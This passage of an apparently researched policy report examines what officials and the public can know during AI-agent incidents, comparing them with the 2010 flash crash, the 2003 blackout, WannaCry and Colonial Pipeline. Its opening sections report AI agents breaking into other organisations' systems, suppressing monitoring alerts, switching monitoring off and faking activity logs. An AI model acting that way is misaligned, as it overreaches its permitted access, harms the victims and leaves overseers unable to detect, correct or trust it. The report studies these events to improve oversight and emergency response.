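| The developer | The instructions, reasoning and commands of its own models, if it keeps logs | Damage inside the victim's systems, copies of a model running elsewhere, and other developers' models |
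| The victim | What the intruder did on the victim's own systems | Which model it was, why it attacked and whom else it attacked |
| A cloud company whose service the agent used | Which account was active, and when | Whether the account's owner or an agent was in control |
| A government agency | Whatever the others report, and its own intelligence | Most of the rest, unless it asks |

After Hugging Face's notice came out, every frontier developer could have searched its own logs for the attack, but not another developer's. An agency could quickly find an agent's owner by sending every developer the times and addresses of an attack and asking each to check its logs. This would only work if the agency knew about the attack and every developer answered honestly.

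Developers can also miss what their own models are doing. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). An agent that can do this can delay detection. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. But Anthropic's July review found its three break-ins within a week, so logs can be good enough to identify incidents once someone decides to check them.

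When there are several victims, each sees only a fragment. In November 2026, four non-profit organisations took legal action against five AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists some of the places where AI agents had allegedly turned up:

- the University of New Mexico's digital library, which they tried to hack
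- an Australian government health database, which they got into
- the Philadelphia police, who received a false report
- the state of Georgia's vote-count data, which they reached by getting around a paywall.

The press coverage that the complaint cites connects the first two with OpenAI and the last two with Anthropic. A librarian in New Mexico had no reason to share information with a health department in Australia. Similarly, if an agent altered a dozen appointments at each of thirty hospitals, each hospital might blame a clerk or a software update. Only the developer, or an agency that heard from several hospitals, could see that the changes had one cause.

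The problem also affects attacks in which criminals or states deliberately use AI. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) argues in a white paper that each group involved has only "fragmented visibility" of such attacks, and that the most serious gap is the lack of evidence about actual misuse. Over the past three years, most effort has gone into pre-release testing of what models can do.

Chance has so far played a large part in who finds out about AI incidents. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI firms and companies that AI agents had breached, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements.

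### How warnings travel now

In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered their connection through ordinary contact between a customer and a supplier. Governments and companies have been building more formal channels, but few of these would carry a warning about an agent that is still loose.

On 15 July 2026, the day before Hugging Face's notice, the White House said it would formally bring together AI developers and providers of essential services. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes the group's purpose as sharing information about cybersecurity vulnerabilities. This information is useful because it lets a hospital fix flaws in its software, but it differs from information about an attack under way. If the hospital learned that an agent was exploiting a flaw that afternoon, it might disconnect its booking system.

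In October, a White House task force on AI did not include CISA, the US cybersecurity agency (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). CISA was still missing in November, and experts warned that the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). Those operators are used to dealing with CISA, and a crisis is a bad time for them to start working with an unfamiliar agency.

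On 12 November, a US AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relayed a Reuters story. The 2015 law that protects companies legally when they share information about cyber threats was then close to expiring. If it lapses, company lawyers will have a new reason to advise against sharing that information.

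Industry has its own schemes for sharing information. In August, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that includes the chipmaker Nvidia, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange to share intelligence about threats from AI agents (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). On 16 September, OpenAI introduced a voluntary framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports about behaviour the company had observed over the previous six months. Reports published that long afterwards help researchers but come too late to serve as warnings.

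The framework's internal side may matter more in an emergency. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) described a new process that OpenAI was rolling out for reporting safety issues internally. Through a good process, the leaders who handled the July server outage could have learned about the message board that another team had already seen.

There is even less provision for sharing information between countries during an incident. On 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents, so that others could learn from one country's or company's failures (AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026)). Learning from failures is worthwhile, but it doesn't require anyone to contact other countries or companies while an incident is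 still under way.

### Plans for an AI emergency

If officials will probably know little at first, they need to decide some things in advance. Several groups have drawn up plans for this, which cover detecting and containing an incident in much more detail than telling the public about it.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Officials in RAND's European exercises struggled with a similar gap. The study recommends a shared definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, rehearsed procedures for escalating a problem, and containment measures that developers prepare beforehand. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone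 notices. It says governments should consider compulsory reporting and should protect employees who disclose risks. None of the main recommendations is about public warnings, although a protected whistleblower might warn the public.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, has adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for approaching threats. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose seven indicators, including deception, resistance to shutdown and the unauthorised acquisition of resources. They combine these into warning levels:

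| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation, with no indicators |
| 1 | Indicators in research settings only |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use, with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents in real use, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
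| 5 | Fundamental loss of control, with harm on a large scale and few ways to contain it |

The events of 2026 are hard to place on this scale, even though a single number sounds ideal for informing the public. OpenAI's agents took resources without permission, faked logs and harmed a real company, which seems to fit level 4. But the agents were in a test, and level 4 is defined for incidents in real use. Two careful analysts could easily announce different levels, which would produce the mixed messages that the CDC warns about.

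Even an agreed level would describe the general state of AI, not a particular emergency, and it comes with no advice about what to do. The scale is for policymakers, companies and researchers, who need it. The Institute ran two tabletop exercises and found a gap in people's understanding of what losing control of an AI system could involve.

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) propose inventing a wide range of crises and asking what a government would have to be able to do in each. They consider loss of control, concentration of power, and AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks, and vary features such as whether anyone intended the harm. They object to planning for the most likely AI disaster because nobody can say which one that is. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away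 and those with an estimated likelihood below one in 100,000 years.

For each crisis and each capability, the raters first decide whether the capability applies, whether the government could use it in time, and whether it is necessary. They then score how well it would work and what side effects it would have. In a pilot, they rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each, so the results are illustrative. In the great majority of cases, the government could not have used the capability in time without preparing beforehand. Some loss-of-control crises needed 12 of the 13, with no substitutes, so lacking any one of them could ruin the response.

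The paper imagines an unreleased model copying itself onto rented computers. It raises the questions of who would detect this, which agency would take charge, whom it should consult and what legal powers it would need, but not who would tell the public. The same method would suit public warning well, because steps that look easy can be slow. Cancelling Hawaii's false missile alert must have looked easy beforehand, but it took 38 minutes.

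China's framework is the only one of these that a government has adopted. In February 2025, the National Emergency Response Plan listed "artificial intelligence security" among the risks to monitor, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September, a national standards committee issued guidelines for companies that offer generative AI, with ten incident categories and four severity levels. The guidelines follow the four phases of the country's Emergency Response Law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

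Companies are supposed to prepare, monitor continuously, act swiftly and assess their own response afterwards. Zhang and colleagues do not include warning the public among the tasks they describe for companies. The Emergency Response Law provides for colour-graded public warnings about hazards such as storms, but it is unclear whether an escaped agent would trigger one. Zhang and colleagues think China's preparations for AI emergencies are still underdeveloped. Their proposal is mostly about prevention, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

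### What California could find out afterwards

Officials might hope to fill in the gaps once the emergency is over, as California has tried to do. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November.

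California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI allegedly admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But according to the complaint, the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

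If that is right, four months after the attack, a state with the power to issue subpoenas had a total number of control incidents but no proper list of them. The total is hard to interpret by itself because, under the federal guidelines of October 2026, a control incident can be an event that affects nobody outside the company. The 80 could include many harmless episodes as well as some serious ones. Officials would need the details to tell which were serious and whether anyone still needed a warning.

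The complaint is also one side's case, and it simplifies in places. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's own report says it learned from an internal alert.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a longer version of the statement from CNBC. In it, OpenAI said that since July it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created the disclosure framework. It also said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so.

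The complaint about being singled out has some merit, since Anthropic, Google and Meta also had break-ins, and OpenAI has published far more about the Hugging Face attack than Google has about Gemini's. But the statement does not mention the 80 incidents, and it addresses the subpoena allegation only generally. The court may eventually settle the subpoena dispute. Meanwhile, Californians know that there were more than 80 incidents, and they had received reports on six under OpenAI's framework.

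## What could anyone know during a flash crash?

California has had to ask OpenAI for the records of what its agents did. Stock exchanges, by contrast, record every trade to a fraction of a second, and anyone can follow prices on television. Yet when US share prices collapsed and recovered within about twenty minutes on 6 May 2010, traders, exchanges and regulators did not understand what was happening, and experts still disagree about the cause.

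### How a share can sell for a penny

The price on a trading screen is what the last buyer paid. Suppose buyers have offered to take 100 shares in a company at $40 each, 100 at $39.90 and 100 at $39.50. The only other bid is one cent, from a firm that has to post a price but never expects anyone to accept it. Traders call this a stub quote. Someone who sells 100 shares gets $40 each, but someone who tells a broker to sell 400 at whatever price is available gets one cent each for the last 100. The screen then shows a price of one cent, although nothing has happened to the company.

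Most of the standing offers come from professional firms that buy and sell all day for a small profit on each trade. By 2010 computers did much of this work. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, the securities regulator, said in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (2010) that high-frequency traders, whose programs can trade within thousandths of a second, often accounted for half or more of US share trading. Many of these firms had no duty to keep buying when prices fell, and a flash crash happens when they stop buying while others continue to sell.

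### Twenty minutes on 6 May 2010

The trouble started in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. Investors who fear a fall in the market can sell E-minis as insurance and keep their shares. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, on a day of bad news about Greek debt, a fund management firm began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and quickly passed them back and forth, a pattern that FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* called a "hot potato" effect. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The firm had once needed more than five hours to sell that many contracts, but this time it took about twenty minutes.

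The table combines Schapiro's figures with those in the final report by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. The Dow is an index of 30 large companies.

| Time | What happened | What people could tell at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2:32 | The large sale begins | The seller knew about its own order, but had no reason to expect a crash. Others saw a bad day getting worse |
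| 2:41 to 2:45:27 | Buyers run short, and the E-mini falls by more than 5% | Traders saw the fall but not the reason for it |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange's software stops E-mini trading for five seconds, after which the price starts to recover | The software had detected that further trades could set off a cascade. It had no information about the cause |
| 2:45 to 2:47 | Many trading firms pause their systems, and some shares collapse. The Dow reaches its low, 9.2% down on the day before | Firms did not know whether their data were wrong or something terrible had happened. Television viewers saw prices that made no sense |
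| 2:47 to 3:00 | Most prices recover | People who had traded did not know whether their trades would stand |
| After 4:00 | The exchanges agree which trades to cancel | The public heard that somebody had made a typing error |

Some of the firms that stopped trading told investigators they had feared a "cataclysmic event" that they hadn't heard about yet. The fear was reasonable, but acting on it made the crash worse, because each firm that paused to find out what was wrong also stopped bidding. The firms could see prices falling but didn't know why, which in Endsley's terms is perception without comprehension. Part of the fall they saw was caused by other firms withdrawing their bids because they didn't understand it either.

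On the business channel CNBC, the presenter Jim Cramer saw shares in Procter & Gamble, the maker of household goods, trading at $47, down from $61 when he had last looked. "That is not a real price," he said, and suggested putting in a bid, as VentureBeat recounted. He was right, and he didn't need to know the cause. For most investors, "these prices may be wrong, so don't sell at any price" would have been good advice at 2:46. But viewers couldn't tell whether Cramer was right, and many investors had already left instructions to sell if a price fell far enough, which their brokers' computers carried out automatically.

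The exchanges cancelled trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from the last price before 2:40. According to Schapiro, this affected 286 shares and funds. Someone whose $40 share had sold automatically for $15 got it back, but someone who had sold at $17 did not. Investors who had bought at the bottom, and so helped to end the crash, lost their bargains. Neither buyers nor sellers could have known the cutoff, since the exchanges chose it after the market closed.

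### The typing error that nobody found

CNBC reported that a trader, possibly at the bank Citigroup, had typed a "b" for billion instead of an "m" for million in an order involving Procter & Gamble. CNBC attached disclaimers, VentureBeat noted, but the story was simple and spread quickly. By 4:22 p.m., Glickel and Ventura (2010) had published it on a New York news site, along with Citigroup's statement that it was investigating but had no evidence that it was involved. In Reuters' version, the mistaken order was for E-minis (*International Business Times*, "Citigroup probing rumor of erroneous trade").

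An official statement may have made the rumour more believable. A New York Stock Exchange spokesman said there had been "a number of erroneous trades" (InvestmentNews' *Trading error may have been real source of sell-off*). Exchanges call any trade at a price far from the market's "clearly erroneous", even if nobody made a mistake, but an ordinary reader would have taken the spokesman's phrase as confirmation that somebody had made one.

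Regulators discounted the story on 8 May, according to an update to iTnews' *Computer input error leads to massive Dow losses*. Three days later Schapiro told Congress that nobody had found an input error, though she could not yet rule one out. She said there had been no unusual trading in Procter & Gamble before the wider fall. The company's shares had fallen because of the crash. She also said the SEC had found no sign of hackers or terrorists.

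Investors had to make decisions before then. The Los Angeles Times article *Stocks' plunge is a troubling mystery*, published while regulators were still searching for a cause, quoted Roxy Lopez, a Phoenix musician who had just begun buying shares again. She now planned to stop because she didn't trust the market. Nobody could have honestly reassured her. A congressman said the New York Stock Exchange had told him the same thing could happen the next day.

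The rumour was wrong but plausible. On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader's typing error briefly sent some European share indexes down by as much as 8%, and the bank had admitted it by the next day (Mellor, 2022, *One Citi trader’s bungled inputting error sparked a flash crash*). The public can have an explanation within a day when a firm knows that it caused a crash, but no firm had that knowledge in 2010.

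### Five months to a report, five years to an arrest

Twelve days after the crash, the CFTC and SEC published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), which offered six lines of inquiry and warned that further data might substantially change them. The report described the large seller but did not name it, because the law generally forbids the CFTC from disclosing such details about a trader. The public learned the name from Reuters, which had already identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager from Kansas (FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*).

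The final report came out on 1 October, almost five months after the crash (Schapiro and Gensler (2010), in *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*). It gave the large sale a central role, along with nervous markets and buyers who withdrew. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded that there was "no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*).

CME, the company that runs the futures exchange, objected the same day. It pointed out that Waddell & Reed's sale made up less than 9% of E-mini trading while it lasted, and that the firm sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. CME was hardly neutral, since it earns fees from the high-frequency traders whom others blamed. But its second point is a good one. If the sale was enough to cause a crash, the larger part, sold as prices rose, should have stopped the recovery. More plausibly, the sale was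 damaging because so few buyers were left at 2:45.

High-frequency traders are the other main suspects. By June 2010, more than 80% of US retail financial advisers in one survey blamed computers and high-frequency trading, according to slides by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, *The Flash Crash*. These economists, some of whom worked at the CFTC, had data on every E-mini trade that day. In an early version of their study, they concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made prices swing more. In the final version, published in 2017, they emphasise that the most active of these traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. The findings are compatible, because trading that is harmless on a calm day can do damage when other traders have left the market. In another study, also called *The Flash Crash*, Albert Menkveld and Bart Zhou Yueshen put more weight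 on a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices in line between separate markets.

On 21 April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a 37-year-old who traded from his parents' house near Heathrow airport. US prosecutors accused him of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them, so that other traders see more sellers than there are. They had filed the charges in February, according to the Justice Department announcement carried by Mondo Visione (2015). A separate civil complaint stayed sealed until the arrest (CFTC, 2015).

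Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but his plea did not establish that he had caused the crash. He had used similar methods on many days when no crash followed, and on 6 May he switched his program off shortly before the steepest fall. He probably added to the imbalance but was not its main cause. Themis Trading's *The UK Flash Crash Spoofer Case Brings More Questions Than Answers* (2015) argued that the more important question was why regulators had let the alleged manipulation go on for five years. The CFTC alleged that it had continued until at least 6 April 2015, two weeks before his arrest, so slow attribution had left an active manipulator in the market.

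### A false message and an unexplained swing

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to claim that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow fell by about 1% within three minutes. The AP and the White House denied the story, and prices recovered within a few more minutes.

This recovery, unlike the one in 2010, followed an explanation. The market had reacted to a single claim, and people at the White House could see that it was false. They were easy to reach and had good reason to speak quickly. Investors could manage without knowing who had carried out the hack, which took much longer to establish. A group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility that day, but US prosecutors did not announce charges against alleged members until March 2016.

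The swing in US government bonds on 15 October 2014 had no such simple explanation. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., bond prices shot up and fell back, with no news to account for it. The interest rate on ten-year bonds moved over a wider range that day than on all but three days since 1998, and each of those three had followed a major policy announcement. Five US authorities studied the event for nine months and reported in July 2015 that they had found no single cause. They described several contributing factors, such as weak economic data that morning and trading firms cutting the amounts they offered to buy and sell.

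Officials had good data from the main electronic trading platforms, though not from every part of the bond market, and they still could not attribute the event to one cause. Some events probably don't have a single cause, so a company or government that promises to comment only after finding "the cause" may never comment.

### Stopping before understanding

The five-second pause is the most encouraging part of the 2010 crash. Its designers had decided in advance what pattern of orders should trigger it, so nobody had to diagnose the problem, confer or take the blame for stopping the market during the crash. One recovery doesn't prove that the pause worked, since buyers might have come back anyway. But the CFTC and SEC noted that the exchange's software had also paused E-mini trading several times in similar conditions during the 2008 financial crisis.

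Other safeguards failed that afternoon. The rule for halting the whole market required the Dow to fall by 10% before 2:30 p.m. or by 20% after that, when the crash happened. It fell by 9.2%. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Procter & Gamble and then stopped it for 90 seconds, but buyers and sellers moved to other exchanges, the Los Angeles Times reported. The E-mini, however, trades on only one exchange, so when that exchange paused trading, traders could not move elsewhere.

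Regulators acted before they had a full explanation. On 20 May, early in the investigation, the SEC told Congress that it was working with the exchanges on trading pauses for individual shares that would apply in all markets at once. The pauses began in June. *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings* had called for "deep breath mechanisms" of this kind.

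The exchanges now block trades too far from a share's recent average price, and stop trading in it for five minutes if the price stays at the limit. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 halts the whole market for 15 minutes, unless it comes near the end of the day. The fall on 6 May 2010 would have triggered this halt, and falls in March 2020 did so four times. The futures exchange's automatic pauses also went off several times on 9 April 2025, after an announcement that the US would suspend some tariffs (Interactive Brokers). There was real news behind those price movements. The software could not distinguish them from movements without news behind them, but that distinction wasn't needed, because a short pause does little enough harm to use in both cases.

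Trading pauses can also do harm. On the morning of 24 August 2015, they stopped trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. With so many shares paused, traders could not work out the value of the funds that owned them, and some funds fell much further than their holdings did. A pause gives people time to think but also removes a source of information, so hundreds of uncoordinated pauses can leave people more confused than before.

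### A record of every order

Investigators in 2010 had to reconstruct what happened from incompatible records. In the first days, regulators and Wall Street officials went through millions of trades one by one, according to *Regulators scour trades for clues to market plunge* (2010), an Associated Press story in The Financial Express. More than 17 million trades in US-listed shares had taken place between 2 and 3 p.m. alone. Spoofing is particularly easy to miss because the spoof orders never become trades.

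Schapiro wanted a Consolidated Audit Trail, a single record of orders and trades across all the stock exchanges. She expected it to give regulators most of the information they needed in real time and the rest within days. But the rule the SEC adopted in 2012 gave firms until the following morning to report, and reporting did not start until 2020. Officials can therefore use the system to explain a crash afterwards, but not to follow it as it happens. The system also leaves out futures, so it would not contain Waddell & Reed's E-mini sale or Sarao's orders.

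The Consolidated Audit Trail's future is uncertain. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's funding arrangement for it but left the system itself intact (Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025)). The SEC then cut costs, partly by allowing the deletion of data more than five years old (InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback*). Sarao was arrested 15 days before the fifth anniversary of the crash. Under the same rule, the futures exchange could have deleted its records of that afternoon before his case reached court.

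In February 2026 the SEC declined to immediately stop the system's operators from spending money collected under the old arrangement (Corso (2026), in *SEC Rejects Call To Halt Consolidated Audit Trail Spending*). It has since approved a two-year funding model that splits the cost of each trade between the exchange and the two brokers (FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*). A brokers' association and the trading firm Citadel Securities are challenging an SEC order on the audit trail in the same appeals court. In May 2026 the industry group SIFMA asked to file a brief supporting their case and their request for a stay (SIFMA's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026)), and twelve members of Congress also backed the challengers (Cotton (2026), in *Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress*).

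Disputes like this are likely wherever the law requires detailed records, including any it may one day require of AI developers, because the cost is visible every year while the benefit appears only after a disaster. But if the exchange failed to keep its orders from 6 May 2010, nobody can go back and record them.

### Why AI agents are harder to follow and to stop

Everyone could see that something was wrong with the market by 2:47 p.m., because prices are public. AI agents have no equivalent public signal. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for two days in July 2026, and no public indicator changed. The public may not even know that an AI incident is happening, whereas in a market crash its main difficulty is understanding what it sees.

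An AI incident is also harder to stop than a flash crash. A few exchanges can halt nearly all trading in US shares, and they agree on the rules beforehand. Stopping an escaped agent in one place may only move its activity elsewhere, as happened with trading in Procter & Gamble's shares in 2010. If the model has open weights, no single company can halt every copy. Pausing an agent that runs physical equipment, such as a water pump, could itself be dangerous, whereas the five-second pause in E-mini trading hurt hardly anyone. If an agent copies a hospital's patient files, nobody can undo that the way the exchanges could cancel a one-cent sale on the evening of the crash.

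An AI company's records are also less secure than an exchange's. Sarao could mislead other traders with his orders, but he couldn't edit the exchange's record of them, so investigators could reconstruct years later what he had done. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs. For its records to be as useful as an exchange's, an AI company would have to keep them somewhere its agents cannot write.

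## What were people told during major cyberattacks and system failures?

Monitoring can fail even when nobody tampers with the records. On 14 August 2003, alarm software froze at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, and its operators didn't notice for about an hour and a half. Soon afterwards, roughly 50 million people in the US and Canada lost their electricity. In three later emergencies (a cyberattack on English hospitals, the shutdown of an American fuel pipeline and a faulty software update), the people in charge learned that something was wrong while they could still act, but what they told everyone else was often late or of little use.

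### Ninety minutes without alarms

FirstEnergy's operators relied on software that alerted them whenever a power line or other important equipment changed state. The last valid alarm came in at 2:14 p.m. Most of the other data on their screens stayed accurate, so they could have used it to check the grid themselves. But the system wasn't set up to alert them if the alarms failed, and they took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was working normally.

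The company's IT staff knew part of the problem. Failing computers automatically paged them at 2:20, 2:41 and 2:54. They restarted the main server at 3:08 and believed they had fixed it, though the alarms were still frozen. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) found no sign that the IT staff told the control room about the failures or asked the operators whether the alarms were working again.

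People outside FirstEnergy kept phoning the company about signs of trouble. At 2:32 a neighbouring utility, AEP, called about a line the two companies shared, which had briefly switched off automatically. It called again at 3:19. FirstEnergy's operator answered that he had no alarm and so saw no problem, and AEP dismissed its own evidence as a "fluke". Between 3:05 and 3:41 FirstEnergy lost three major lines after each touched an overgrown tree. A nuclear plant operator called three times, the last time to say that the plant would not stay connected much longer. Tree trimmers who had seen one of the faults reported it promptly but named the wrong line.

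At 3:42 an operator told the IT staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick." A few minutes later a supervisor warned his manager that they seemed to be losing the system, but FirstEnergy never declared an emergency. Another major line failed at 4:06, and by 4:12 the blackout had spread across parts of eight states and Ontario.

The public had no warning of the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, and some of the first official explanations were wrong. Canadian officials blamed lightning near Niagara and then trouble at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and American authorities denied both. Within hours, US officials said they saw no sign of terrorism, which was probably what many people most wanted to know less than two years after the 11 September attacks. In Cleveland and Detroit, where water pumps had lost power, the authorities told residents to boil their water, advice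 they could give without knowing what had caused the blackout.

Some parts of the US went four days without power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force published its *Interim Report* (2003) on the causes in November and its final report the following April. The investigators concluded that the blackout had been preventable, and blamed untrimmed trees, a poor understanding of the grid and inadequate situational awareness. FirstEnergy's operators were slow to piece the clues together mainly because they rarely shared them. One operator worked across the hall from the others, and each kept a separate handwritten log.

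### Hospitals waiting for instructions

WannaCry was ransomware, which locks a computer's files and demands payment to unlock them. On Friday 12 May 2017 it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) gives a timeline for the English health service. The first hospital trusts reported trouble in the late morning. NHS England's emergency team heard of the attack at 1:06 p.m. and declared a major incident at 4 p.m. Officials did not decide until 6:45 p.m. that NHS England would lead the response.

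The Department of Health had a plan for cyberattacks but had never tested it locally. Staff who needed help rang NHS England, NHS Digital (the service's technology body) or the police. Many hospitals had lost their email, either to the ransomware or because they had switched it off as a precaution, so national bodies could not easily send them instructions. Managers telephoned chief executives, and staff shared information on WhatsApp, which worked well although nobody had planned to use it. Two days later, officials emailed every trust to advise against paying the ransom, but some of the emails did not arrive.

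At least 80 of the 236 trusts suffered disruption, but the ransomware had locked devices at only 34 of them. Some of the other 46 shared records with an infected neighbour. Others received no central advice in time, so they shut down their own systems and went back to pen and paper.

Patients got better guidance than many hospitals did. One trust in Hertfordshire asked people to stay away from its emergency department, ring 111 for urgent advice and ring 999 if a life was in danger. That afternoon, NHS Digital said the attack did not specifically target the health service and there was no evidence so far that anyone had accessed patient data. Those statements covered several of the six questions a first public statement should answer, including what to do and what was still uncertain.

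That evening a security researcher stopped the ransomware from locking more computers by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran. He did not realise at first that this would disable it. The attack still led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments, and at least 139 patients lost an urgent appointment for possible cancer. Nobody counted the cancellations at GP surgeries or the ambulances that hospitals turned away, so the full harm is unknown.

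The auditors also found that the most useful warning had come weeks earlier, in March and April, when NHS Digital told trusts to install the Microsoft update that would have protected most of the affected computers. NHS Digital had no formal way of checking whether they had done so, and no power to make them.

### Queues for fuel

Colonial Pipeline carries fuel from the Gulf Coast to New York Harbor and supplies nearly half of what the East Coast uses. Just before 5 a.m. on Friday 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on one of its office computers. By 6:10 the company had shut all 5,500 miles of pipeline. Its chief executive testified that this was a precaution, because Colonial did not know how far the attackers had got and wanted to keep them out of the separate network that controlled the pipeline (Blount, 2021, *Testimony of Joseph Blount*).

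The company contacted the FBI that morning. CISA also learned of the attack, but its acting director later told senators he doubted that Colonial would have called his agency if the FBI had not brought it in. Blount disputed this. Even so, some officials were confused about the incident. According to *Ransomware cyberattack shuts down major US pipeline, company says* (Lenthang and Margolin, 2021), an early FEMA report put the start of the attack at 7 p.m. on Friday. The attack had begun about fourteen hours earlier.

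Colonial told the public on Friday that a cyberattack had led it to halt the pipeline, The Washington Times (2021) reported. Its later announcements are collected in Colonial Pipeline's *Media Statement Update*:

- **Saturday 8 May:** The attack involved ransomware.
- **Sunday 9 May:** The company was working on a restart plan, with no date.
- **Monday 10 May:** It hoped to restore most of the service by the end of the week.
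- **Wednesday 12 May:** It began restarting the pipeline at about 5 p.m.
- **Thursday 13 May:** The whole system was running again, though deliveries would take several days to return to normal.

The FBI named the ransomware group, DarkSide, on the Monday (Fuel Oil News' *Colonial Pipeline System Disruption* (2021)). Drivers in Georgia still couldn't tell from any of this whether to fill up. Colonial's statements thanked the "traveling public" for its patience but did not advise people on buying fuel. This was partly excusable, since the company owns neither the fuel nor the filling stations.

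Advice came from the government instead, mostly after the queues had formed. On Tuesday the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, told drivers they had no reason to hoard, because the pipeline should be largely working by the weekend. On Wednesday the consumer safety agency warned people not to put petrol in plastic bags. On Thursday President Biden asked Americans not to buy more than they needed. By then many stations had run out of petrol. Hulsey (2021) reported that the rush emptied about 16,000 of them.

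Colonial also deliberately hid that Blount had paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. He kept the payment quiet to protect the recovery work and deny the attackers publicity, then confirmed it on 19 May. Drivers lost nothing by not knowing, although other companies deciding whether to pay a ransom might have wanted to know.

At a June hearing, printed in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), Senator Rob Portman said people had panic-bought because they didn't know how long the shortage would last. He also cited news reports that the attackers had got in with a stolen password on an account that lacked a second security check. Investigators traced the break-in to 29 April, eight days before the note.

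### An explanation behind a login

CrowdStrike sells security software to large organisations. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, just after midnight in New York and early afternoon in Sydney, it sent out a faulty update that made Windows computers crash and, in many cases, crash again whenever they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that more than eight million computers crashed. Airlines grounded flights, and banks, hospitals and broadcasters also had problems.

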